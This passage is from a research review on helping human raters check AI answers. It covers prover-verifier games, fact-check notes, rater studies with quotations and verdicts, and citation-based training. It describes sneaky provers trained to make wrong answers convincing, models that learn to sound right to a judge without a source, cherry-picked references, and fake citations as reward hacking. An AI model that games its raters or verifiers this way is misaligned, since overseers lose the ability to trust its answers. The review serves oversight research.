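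The critics are right that the numbers shouldn't be used to estimate how much standard training misleads people, and they accept that rewarding human approval can create an incentive to mislead. The experiment is more informative for what it showed by accident, which is that a writer with too little information learned to sound right when it was trained by a judge that had no source. A rater who judges the Sydney answer without outside information is in much the same position as that judge.

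### Training answers for a weaker checker

Another approach trains the judge along with the writer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested this at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics. By "legible" they mean that the reasoning is clear and easy to check. A large model, called the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores them. The training repeats two stages:

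1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover practises two roles on other problems. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones.

At the start of each new round, the verifier trains from scratch on a mixture that includes the latest sneaky solutions, so tricks that worked before should stop working. In the ideal outcome, which real models only approximate, the helpful prover is always correct, the verifier always accepts its solutions (completeness), and no prover can get a wrong solution accepted (soundness).

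Human contractors then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Over the rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged them about as well as solutions from the starting model, which solved fewer problems correctly. When Kirchner and colleagues instead trained a prover only for correctness, it began solving each problem in several ways and eventually wrote largely unintelligible text that still ended in the right answer. In a pilot study whose design they describe as flawed, they also rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier, without assigning it a role, and found no significant change in how well people judged its solutions.

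Training for legibility lowered accuracy to about 60% for the helpful prover, compared with 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". They suspected that they had made it larger than necessary by training the model to make its working readable. They suggested using one model to solve the problem and a second to explain the solution.

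### Separating solving from explaining

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) first train a solver for accuracy and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work for a small verifier and must keep the solver's final answer, even if that answer is wrong. The translator also has a "sneaky" role, in which it writes arguments for wrong answers.

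On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. The ordinary game, in which one model both solves and explains, reached only 22.3%. The small loss from translation follows almost automatically from the design, because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The gap between 56.9% and 22.3% is harder to interpret, since Kim and Lee acknowledge that their ordinary prover may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

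The experiment shows that a separate explainer can preserve accuracy. The translations also became shorter and more structured, but the experiment didn't test whether people found them easier to check.

The translator faces the same difficulty as any rewriter that must keep a wrong answer. In Kim and Lee's theory, it gets a higher reward for a more convincing text, even when the solver is wrong. This would do no harm with the perfect verifier that the theory predicts, but a real verifier will accept some of those texts. In their experiment, Kim and Lee tried to prevent this by penalising convincing texts for wrong answers. The program compared four translations at a time, and the penalty grew with how far a text's score was above their average. But any text that scored below the average lost a flat two points, and with only four texts, the penalty for a convincing one was always less than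 two. So even for a wrong answer, the translator was penalised less for a text slightly above average than for one that looked doubtful, which is the opposite of what a reward meant to help raters should do.

### Why facts may be different

These games may not work as well for factual questions. A verifier that learns to check additions on one set of problems can use that skill on another because the numbers are in the text, but learning that the Australian Parliament sat in Melbourne doesn't help it judge an answer about volcanoes. Without a source, a small verifier would have to judge new factual answers from memory and from features of the writing, such as vagueness or odd emphasis. The sneaky prover would then learn to avoid those features, and training could make its wrong answers harder to spot.

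Giving the verifier a document or a search tool would make checking facts more like checking arithmetic. The helpful prover could earn reward by quoting a passage that settles the question, and the verifier could learn to reject quotations that don't appear in the source or are about something else. Neither experiment tried this, as both used grade-school mathematics. Both also needed an answer key to train the models, and Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less relevant where correct answers are expensive to collect.

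### A test for a good rewrite

A good rewrite makes raters reject more wrong answers without making them reject more correct ones. Whether an answer counts as wrong or correct must depend on the original, not the rewrite. Otherwise, a rewriter that silently corrects errors would easily pass this test, because raters would have fewer wrong answers to reject.

This test is stricter than requiring a higher balanced verifiability score, which can rise even when raters reject fewer wrong answers. Hedging every answer would also fail. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and hedging raises the rejection rate for both correct and wrong answers by ten percentage points, raters reject nine more correct answers and only one more wrong one. The annotated version is the most likely to pass, and the oracle-rephrase results come close to passing with model raters.

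Training can also produce answers that roughly meet this standard on factual questions. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) used trivia questions to train models to express confidence so that listeners would accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. Human listeners accepted fewer wrong answers from the trained model than from the original, and rejected only one more correct answer. The training also made the models decline to answer more often. Like hedging, though, the method can't expose errors that the model makes with high confidence.

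Adding more notes or quotations won't necessarily improve the result. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a reviewer who checks a claim in several steps and rejects it as soon as it fails one. Each additional check is another chance to catch a false claim, but also another chance to reject a true one. Suppose a false claim passes each check half the time, a true one passes 97% of the time, and the checks are independent. Five checks then accept only 3% of false claims, but the share of true claims accepted falls to 86%. Zhang and colleagues can guarantee limits on both kinds of error, but only if someone supplies limits on how often each check is wrong. This is possible for a conference schedule, because a reviewer can pick requirements at random, but for a note about Australian history the error rates would have to be measured.

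A developer needs a fairly large experiment to show that a rewrite doesn't make raters reject more correct answers. If raters normally reject about 10% of correct answers, estimating the difference to within five percentage points takes roughly 280 independent judgments of correct answers with the rewrite and another 280 without it. With only 50 in each condition, the margin of error is about 12 points, so a rewrite could double the share of correct answers that raters reject and the developer might not notice.

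## What human raters do with evidence, explanations and verdicts

Zhu and colleagues tested oracle-rephrase only with model raters, so their results don't show what people would do with a fact-check note. A note can contain a verdict, the reasoning behind it and a quotation from a source. Several experiments have measured how well people judge a claim or an AI answer when they see one or more of these beside it. None tested rewritten answers, so applying their results to notes takes some inference.

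People can over-rely or under-rely on such help. Under-relying means staying wrong when the help is right. Measuring over-reliance requires a comparison group without the help, because people also get hard questions wrong on their own.

### An assistant for checking Gemini's sentences

Jain and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments. Their participants judged 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check each sentence claim by claim against web search results. For each claim, the model gave word-for-word quotations, its reasoning and a verdict. It rated a sentence "accurate" overall only if it found every claim accurate.

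For example, one output checks the claim that strawberries provide a significant part of a day's vitamin C. It quotes one page on how much vitamin C an adult needs (40 mg a day) and another on how much 100 g of strawberries contains (58.8 mg).

The researchers ran the program 50 times on every sentence, discarded outputs in the wrong format, and took the most common overall verdict. The program's confidence was the share of the remaining outputs that had that verdict. If 20 of 33 remaining outputs had the verdict "accurate", the confidence was 61%.

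The program rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided people. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right on only 60.5%, while the majority vote was right on 71.3%. These are the sentences for which a developer most needs human raters, and an assistant that is less accurate than the raters could easily make their judgments worse.

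Jain and colleagues therefore compared ten conditions, with an average of 72 people in each. Each person took part in only one condition. One group worked unaided. Eight groups saw different selections from the program's output, from the search results alone to everything, including the confidence score. The last group saw a "debate" made up of two full outputs, one with arguments that the sentence was accurate and the other with arguments that it was inaccurate. All participants could search the web themselves, and those with assistance read warnings that it might mislead them.

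### Quotations helped without misleading raters

The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 low-confidence sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other published figures.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Program's verdict right | Program's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
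| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(One chart caption gives the unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but the appendix has 67.3%, which also fits the split between right and wrong verdicts.)

Search results with quotations raised accuracy by 6 points and were the only form of assistance with a statistically significant overall gain. They helped where the program's verdict was right and did no detectable harm where it was wrong. Adding the program's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy much more where the program was right, by about 15 points, but lowered it by about 16 points where the program was wrong. These raters also saw the quotations, so having the evidence didn't stop them from following wrong verdicts.

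Showing raters only an overall verdict did no statistically significant harm, though the result was close to significant. Showing a verdict with a confidence score did significant harm, even without any reasoning. Search results without quotations neither helped nor hurt. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored them, but this group took the longest over each sentence, so it seems more likely that they read the results and didn't find what they needed.

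The overall gain from quotations isn't certain. Its p-value was 0.023, but the experiment tested nine forms of assistance, and if those comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong nearly one time in five. The figures for sentences with wrong verdicts are also imprecise. Judging by the standard errors published for other conditions, quotations could have lowered accuracy on those sentences by about five points without the experiment detecting it.

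Quotations are likely to help raters even when the program's verdict is wrong, because the program may find the right passage but misread it. A rater who sees only the passage can still read it correctly. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they sorted sentences by the final verdict and not by the quality of the evidence, so some of their "wrong" cases may have come with good quotations.

### Dividing sentences between the AI and people

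The researchers then combined the program with human raters. They used the program's verdict on every sentence where its confidence was above 62%, and the raters' majority vote on the other 280. The program was right on about 92% of the sentences it decided, so the combined accuracy depended mainly on how much better the raters did on the rest.

With unaided people, the combined system was right on 89.3% of all sentences. The researchers then repeated the condition with search results and quotations, using 264 people, to get enough ratings for a majority vote. This vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences and raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. The program alone was right on 87.7%.

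This is a real achievement, but it took a lot of work. The 264 raters averaged 14.8 sentences an hour, or about four minutes per sentence. Unaided raters in the first round averaged 25 an hour, but their sentences were easier. At five or six ratings per sentence, the 280 sentences took roughly 100 hours. The combined system labeled about 69 more sentences correctly than the program alone, so each additional correct label took about an hour and a half of rating.

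The method also needs a confidence score that tracks accuracy. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they reported results on, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

Their figures also suggest when a verdict would be worth showing. Let *a* be the share of sentences on which the program is right. Individual raters with quotations are then right on

0.793*a* + 0.640(1 − *a*)

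of the sentences, and those who also see reasoning and verdicts are right on

0.86*a* + 0.45(1 − *a*).

Showing verdicts gives the higher accuracy when *a* is above about 74%. But when *a* is above about 76%, the program alone is more accurate than either group of raters. Showing verdicts would therefore be the best choice only between those two values, and a developer hardly needs the rater on sentences where the program is reliable enough for its verdicts to help.

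This calculation assumes that people treat easy sentences the same way as these hard ones, which can't be quite right. But its result fits what Jain and colleagues found for higher-confidence sentences. On those sentences, some of the fuller outputs helped raters more than quotations did, but using them didn't improve the combined system because the program was still more accurate alone.

### When raters gain experience

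In a later round, the researchers recruited from the same pool of people, many of whom had by then practised this task or similar ones. Unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, slightly above the earlier raters' accuracy with quotations. Quotations no longer improved accuracy significantly, and the full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, lowered it to 70.0%.

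The combined system showed the same pattern:

| Who rated the 280 low-confidence sentences | Combined accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| Nobody (program alone) | 87.7% |
| First round, unaided | 89.3% |
| Repeat with quotations, open to earlier participants | 91.3% |
| Later round, unaided | 90.3% |
| Later round, quotations | 90.5% |
| Later round, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Later round, full output with confidence | 88.9% |

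These results cast some doubt on how much the quotations contributed to the 91.3%. The researchers compared that figure with the unaided ratings from the first round, but people from earlier experiments could take part in the repeat, and Jain and colleagues say practice may have helped them. In the later round, where people in both conditions were equally practised, quotations added only 0.2 points. But that round had fewer ratings per sentence, which makes a majority vote less reliable, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the 91.3%.

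A likely explanation is that the quotations helped new raters with tasks they couldn't yet do well, such as finding a relevant page and the decisive sentence in it. Once raters had learned to do this themselves, the assistant could add little except its verdicts, which were worse than theirs on these sentences. Another possibility is that the better raters were more likely to come back, so the pool improved without anyone learning much.

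Jain and colleagues offered some groups a bonus equal to an hour's pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. These raters worked more slowly, but overall accuracy didn't rise significantly. On the sentences that the program got wrong, unaided raters were more accurate with the bonus (67.1%) than without it (61.4%), but raters who saw the program's reasoning and verdicts still followed the wrong ones. Lack of effort apparently wasn't the only reason raters over-relied on the program.

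### Reading passages takes longer than reading an explanation

An earlier experiment found a similar contrast between evidence and explanations. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people each judge 20 claims, half of them true, in one of five conditions. The claims came from a game in which players write statements about Wikipedia articles to fool each other. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, wrote the explanations from ten retrieved Wikipedia passages, and 78% of the explanations gave the correct verdict.

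| What participants saw | Right when the explanation was right | Right when the explanation was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | not stated |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% | not stated |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Overall, people were right 59% of the time with the claim alone, 73% with passages and 74% with an explanation. But when the explanation was wrong, they were right less than half the time. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have noticed that anything was wrong.

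Explanations saved a minute and a half per claim. Adding the passages to the explanation eliminated that saving and didn't significantly reduce the damage from wrong explanations. But with only 16 people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

Participants' comments show how some of them caught the errors. Those who saw only the explanation mostly noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx, New York. Participants who also saw the passages more often relied on those. A current model would contradict itself less often, so people would have fewer of the clues they used most.

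For about a fifth of the claims, the ten passages didn't include all the evidence needed, and people did worse on those claims. One participant accepted the false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times, even though they found just a couple of tours in the passages and nothing about eleven.

A more recent experiment at Australia's national science agency, using current software, reached a similar result. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check details that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the whole article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the extracted answer, and a third had a model's explanation. The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time. People with the paragraphs were about as accurate as those with the whole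 article, but people with explanations missed more of the errors.

The explanations were at an unusual disadvantage because the prompt told the model to justify the answer even when it was wrong. The model sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead, but the study mostly tested one-sided arguments, not explanations from an honest checker. A justification written by the answering model is one-sided in much the same way. Irons and colleagues also found preliminary signs that over-reliance was worse for complex answers, and they suggest that people may need the whole document for those.

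### Arguments on both sides

If a single explanation persuades people too easily, a developer could show them explanations for and against the claim. In Si and colleagues' experiment, showing both sides raised accuracy from 35% to 56% where the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where the single explanation was right. Showing both sides didn't do significantly better than showing passages in either case.

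Participants mostly chose the side that sounded stronger, which is a poor test when a model can argue well for anything. For example, ChatGPT argued for and against the false claim that Joe Torre ranked third in career wins among baseball managers. When arguing against the claim, it correctly ranked him fifth, but when arguing for it, it just repeated that he was third. A reader without the source has no way to tell which number is right.

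The debate condition in Jain and colleagues' experiment also included the quotations, but its raters' overall accuracy was 64.9%, the lowest of the ten conditions. They didn't over-rely on the program, but they also gained nothing when it was right. They had about twice as much text to read as any other group, and many may have given up reading it. Palod and colleagues had better results with two-sided arguments about exam problems, where a reader can check some of the steps without a source.

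Showing people two short answers may work better than showing them two long arguments. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment with 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when its preferred answer was right and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, when it was wrong. However, the people who saw these answers still adopted wrong ones more often than not.

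### Getting people to look at the source

Evidence can help only if people read it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Each participant saw all eight combinations of right or wrong answers, with or without an explanation, and with or without clickable sources.

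Explanations made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers. Sources made people less likely to follow wrong answers and more likely to follow right ones, though they increased the following of right answers less than explanations did. People also followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. That result rests on only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, and the contradictions arose naturally instead of being randomly assigned, so something else about those three questions could be responsible.

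Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Show me the evidence* that participants opened at least one source only 22–28% of the time. They suggest that the sources may have helped mainly by looking credible. That appearance can't explain the whole effect, because an unread link to a respectable website should make a wrong answer look better, not worse. The people who clicked probably account for much of the improvement. The researchers had also made sure that the sources contained correct information, whereas a real system may link to a page that supports its mistake.

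Warren and colleagues made the evidence much easier to reach. Their 208 participants judged an AI system's verdicts on eight claims and could click to open two documents for each claim in the same window. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Explanations made people somewhat less likely to open every document. The share who did was 83% among those who saw no explanation and 55–57% among those who saw one.

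It may help even more if people search for themselves. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 560 people rate the accuracy of answers to TruthfulQA questions. For each question, models had written a correct answer, a slightly wrong one and a badly wrong one. One group saw only the answers, another also saw the top three Google results, and a third ran the search themselves. Nobody saw a verdict. The table gives the average ratings, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

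| Condition | Correct answer | Slightly wrong | Badly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Three search results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Showing people search results roughly doubled the gap between their ratings of correct and slightly wrong answers, from 0.32 points to 0.62, and letting them search for themselves raised it to 0.74. Both kinds of search made people more critical of wrong answers, but only their own searches made them more confident in correct ones. The quality of the results can't explain this difference, because in both conditions about 91% contained a correct answer. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people are suspicious when an AI system provides evidence for its own answer. The slightly wrong answers still got ratings above the middle of the scale, so people missed many subtle errors even with the right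 information available.

People can open a source without checking the answer against it. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool while getting information from a chatbot, but some still relied too much on the chatbot. A few checked its answer by asking the same chatbot again.

### Why explanations seemed harmless in one experiment

Warren and colleagues found no sign that explanations increased over-reliance, which seems to contradict the other experiments. One group saw explanations of the AI system's verdict, another saw explanations of its uncertainty, and a third saw neither. The table shows how often people used the system's verdict.

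| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Verdict wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |

The most important difference is the comparison group. People in the "no explanation" group still saw the system's verdict and a percentage for its certainty, so if the verdict misled people, it misled all three groups. Jain and colleagues and Si and colleagues compared their explanations with no AI verdict at all, so their results include the effects of both the verdict and the reasoning.

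Kim and colleagues also showed everyone the AI system's answer, but explanations increased over-reliance in their experiment. The content of the explanations probably matters. Warren and colleagues' explanations quoted or summarised the two documents, referring to them by number, and readers could compare the explanations with the originals in the same window. One participant reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading the explanations. Kim and colleagues' explanations gave supporting details that people often couldn't easily check.

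The tasks were different too. Warren and colleagues asked people whether to use the AI system's verdict or do more research. Participants who were unsure could easily avoid a commitment by choosing more research, but a rater who must accept or reject an answer doesn't have that option. The researchers had originally asked whether the claim was true or false, but changed the question because people in a trial concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI system.

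The result is also imprecise, because each group made about 280 judgments of wrong verdicts, which gives a margin of error of about eight points on a difference between groups. The 4-point difference between verdicts with and without explanations could be chance, but explanations could also have increased over-reliance by about ten points without the experiment detecting it.

Raters' experience may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Most of these experiments recruited ordinary people online, and only Jain and colleagues followed raters as they gained practice. They found that quotations that helped one group could be useless to a more experienced one. Full-time raters may differ even more from the people in these experiments.

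The experiments give stronger support for showing people evidence than for showing them verdicts. Warren and colleagues' result suggests that an explanation tied closely to the evidence may do little further harm once people have seen a verdict. It doesn't show that the verdict itself is harmless, and in Jain and colleagues' study, raters followed wrong verdicts even though they had quotations in front of them.

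### What this suggests for fact-check notes

The notes in oracle-rephrase state an objection without evidence, so they are more like the explanations in these experiments than like the quotations. If people respond to them in a similar way, they will catch more errors when the notes are right and make more mistakes when the notes are wrong. A note that quotes a source may be safer, because the rater can compare the quotation with the claim. Both predictions are inferences from a different task, in which people judged a separate sentence with an assistant beside it rather than reading an answer with objections in the text.

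A note may not be neutral even without a verdict. If the program adds quotations only to claims it flags as false, raters will soon learn that a quotation means "wrong" and may stop reading the quotations. Quoting evidence for correct claims too would avoid this, but it would give raters more to read, and four minutes per sentence is already a lot when an answer is long.

The note should also name the source of its quotation. Warren and colleagues removed the names of their sources, so participants tried to judge each document's reliability from its style. Some participants trusted documents more because they contained statistics. A rater who can see that a quotation comes from the Australian constitution doesn't have to rely on such clues.

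A developer who still wants to show a verdict could delay it. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people over-relied less on AI advice when they had to make their own decision before seeing it. A rater could read the quotations and give a provisional rating, then see the checker's verdict and give a final one. The developer could compare the two ratings to measure how often the verdict corrected a mistake and how often it caused one. This measurement would be worth repeating as the raters gain experience, because notes that help in the first week may no longer help after a few months.

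## Training models on raters' judgments of sourced answers

Notes and corrections repair an answer the model has already written. A developer can instead train the model to give its sources with the answer, so that raters have something to check from the start. If the reward comes from the raters' judgments, the model learns to produce whatever evidence convinces them, which may not be good evidence.

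### How WebGPT gathered references

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, OpenAI, 2021) describes a version of the language model GPT-3 that could use a text-only web browser. The model could search with Bing, open links, scroll and quote. When it quoted a passage, the program checked that the words appeared on the page and saved them with the page's title and domain name. The model then used the question and its saved passages to write an answer with numbered citations. People first demonstrated about 6,000 such searches for the model to imitate, mostly for questions from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum.

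Human raters then made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. In the full procedure, they rated how trustworthy the references were, marked how well each claim was supported, and said which answer was more useful overall. They didn't have to research the facts themselves, because Nakano and colleagues considered that too difficult and subjective. A comparison still took about ten minutes, and raters agreed only 73% of the time. The training used only the final preference, and for most of the project the claim-by-claim marking was optional in 90% of comparisons.

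From these preferences, the researchers trained a reward model, which gives each sourced answer a score. If answers A and B score *r*_A and *r*_B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))),

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest score. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. They preferred them to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, with the references removed to make the comparison fairer.

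These figures measure preference rather than accuracy. On TruthfulQA, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. WebGPT sometimes quoted very unreliable pages. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of something and make a wish, it answered that the power of thought can make wishes come true. Nakano and colleagues warn that citations make such answers look more authoritative, and that their training method rewards a model for cherry-picking references that raters will find convincing.

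### Exact quotations in GopherCite

GopherCite, which Menick and colleagues built at DeepMind in 2022, gives a short answer followed by a quotation from a page found with Google Search. While the model writes the quotation, the program permits only text that appears on the page, so the model can't invent quotations.

The raters who judged whether answers were plausible and supported also chose the better answer in each pair. The reward model learned from 33,242 rated pairs. Both the raters and the model were given the quotation but not the rest of the page. The reward was therefore based on roughly what people would see, but neither the raters nor the model could detect when the next sentence on the page contradicted the quotation.

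The table shows how often raters found answers both plausible and supported, on subsets of Natural Questions and ELI5.

| Training and selection | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of good examples, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Imitation, best of 64 answers | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (Natural Questions) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

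Human-written answers with human-chosen evidence scored 83.5% on Natural Questions. The subsets had only 115 and 121 questions, so the margins of error are about six to eight points. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers helped more than reinforcement learning did. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the model's answers less varied, leaving fewer distinct answers to choose from.

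The system can also use these scores to determine when to abstain. When GopherCite answered only the 70% of questions with the highest scores, more than 90% of its answers to Natural Questions and more than 80% of its answers to ELI5 were plausible and supported.

### Supported by a quotation but false

On TruthfulQA, raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. Menick and colleagues then had raters judge the same answers using the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers instead of the quotations, and only 22.4% were rated truthful. At least 36.9% of the answers (59.3 minus 22.4) were therefore rated plausible and supported but not truthful.

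When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it said they burn them and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Both quotations are genuine, and raters marked both answers as supported. Their comments suggest they knew such claims weren't literally true. The instructions ruled out marking such answers as supported, but the training examples hadn't covered slogans or fiction.

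Menick and colleagues also describe a more basic problem: some true answers have no source to quote. Probably no web page says that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so a model that must quote something can't support that answer. GopherCite did correctly answer that people use all of their brains, because articles debunk the myth that they use only 10%. Rewarding quotable answers therefore favours claims that somebody has written down. Many negative claims are also hard to support with a quote. To show that no American president was ever an AI researcher, the model would need a source on the occupation of every president.

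A single quotation can also mislead by omission. For example, a rater may find a medical study's result convincing without knowing that several later studies failed to reproduce it. Both research teams suggest having a second model look for opposing evidence, but the experiments with human raters give only mixed support for this.

### Paying only for answers without contradictions

Raters who take ten minutes per comparison are too slow for a long training run. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use a program instead. They collect up to ten web pages for each training question. When the model answers, the program picks the eight passages most relevant to the answer, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the answer contradicts them. The reward is 1 if it finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise, so one wrong date in a long answer reduces the reward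 to 0.

The researchers describe this as rewarding only answers that are entirely correct, but the rule is looser than that. The answer "Sydney" scores 0 if one of the eight passages says that the Australian Parliament sat in Melbourne, but it scores 1 if all eight are about Sydney's harbour.

During training, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the program moves it towards those that beat the group's average. The strength of the push for answer *i* is

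*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If two of eight answers pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing answer gets +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. A further penalty keeps the trained model close to the original.

For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the share of incorrect claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, which Chen and colleagues report as a 39.3% reduction. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 while the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model mostly learned to leave out what it had been getting wrong. No human raters took part, and the test was stricter than the reward because the model that judged the claims required evidence for each one, not just the absence of a contradiction.

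The model learned to say "I don't know" on short questions. The next table covers PopQA, a set of factual questions, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Some entries are calculated from the published rates.

| Response | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.4% | 18.0% | 48.8% | 44.2% |
| Wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
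| "I don't know" | 8.4% | 55.2% | 1.2% | 27.5% |

On PopQA, training reduced the model's rate of wrong answers by 44 points and its rate of correct answers by only about two. When the researchers made it guess, it was as accurate as before training, so it had lost no knowledge.

The reward alone would teach the model to abstain whenever it wasn't certain, because "I don't know" contradicts no document and always earns 1, while an answer with an 80% chance of passing earns 0.8 on average. Only the penalty for moving away from the original model keeps it answering. When Chen and colleagues set that penalty too low, the model gave very short, uninformative responses.

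Another model, trained with a reward proportional to the share of its claims that the documents supported, drifted towards vague statements. Its win rate on a chat benchmark fell from 54.7% to 42.2%, compared with 53.9% for the model trained on the all-or-nothing reward.

The main limitation for raters is that the documents affect only the reward and never appear in the answer. The model makes fewer mistakes, but raters have no more evidence than before for catching the ones that remain. These mistakes may be harder to catch if the model has learned to abstain on the questions where its errors were obvious.

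### Rewarding citations and refusals separately

Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, put the sources back into the answer. Their model receives a question with a set of documents and must cite documents for its statements. A statement that contains a correct answer earns 0.5. It earns another 0.5 if an automated check finds that the cited document supports it, and loses 0.5 if it doesn't. (There are also small rewards for correct formatting.)

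Under this rule, "Melbourne" with a good citation earns 1, "Melbourne" with an irrelevant citation earns 0, and "Sydney" earns 0 whatever it cites. This fixes the worst flaw in GopherCite's reward, which was that a false answer could score well if its quotation was persuasive. However, every training question now needs a known correct answer.

A second stage of training adds questions that the documents can't answer. The model gets a reward of up to 1 for refusing one of these and none for refusing an answerable question. This is a better rule than Chen and colleagues', which rewards every "I don't know". However, it trains the model to detect whether the documents contain the answer, not whether it could answer correctly without them.

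Sim and colleagues averaged three scores out of 100, for correct answers, suitable refusals and good citations. Training raised this average by 11.5 points in models that reason before answering and by 7.0 points in models that don't. On ASQA, a set of factual questions, Qwen3-8B's citation score rose from 74.7 to 88.0 and its refusal score from 42.0 to 66.7. Training sometimes made answers worse. On the same questions, a smaller Qwen3 model's score for correct answers fell from 62.5 to 51.3 when it didn't use reasoning.

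### Teaching reward models to prefer supported answers

Open questions rarely have an answer key, so developers still need reward models that can judge sourced answers. Ordinary reward models do this badly because they learn from general preferences, which often favour full, helpful-sounding replies. Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues built better ones in *RAGferee* (2025) by changing the training examples. In each pair of answers, the preferred one was relevant and agreed with the retrieved documents, while the rejected one was off-topic or unsupported. If the documents didn't contain the answer, the preferred response said so. The model DeepSeek-V3 labelled the answers.

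Coman and colleagues' best reward model, trained on only 4,000 pairs, chose the better answer in 75.2% of cases on a benchmark of 2,000 pairs. The best comparable model, trained on 80,000 general pairs, did so in 59.7% of cases, and guessing would give 50%. The gap was widest for unanswerable questions. One general reward model scored a proper refusal above an unjustified answer only 8% of the time, so training on its scores would strongly encourage a model to make up answers. Coman and colleagues' four models scored the refusal higher 66–83% of the time.

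When the researchers trained the same models on the same preferences without the retrieved documents, accuracy fell to between 52% and 57%, not much better than guessing. A judge without access to the source learns little about whether an answer agrees with it, however good its training examples are. Wen and colleagues' experiment had the same weakness because their reward model didn't have access to the story.

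### Citations that only look convincing

A rater who rewards cited answers without opening the sources will reward an invented citation as readily as a real one. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether ordinary training makes models invent more citations. He registered his predictions and analysis before querying any model.

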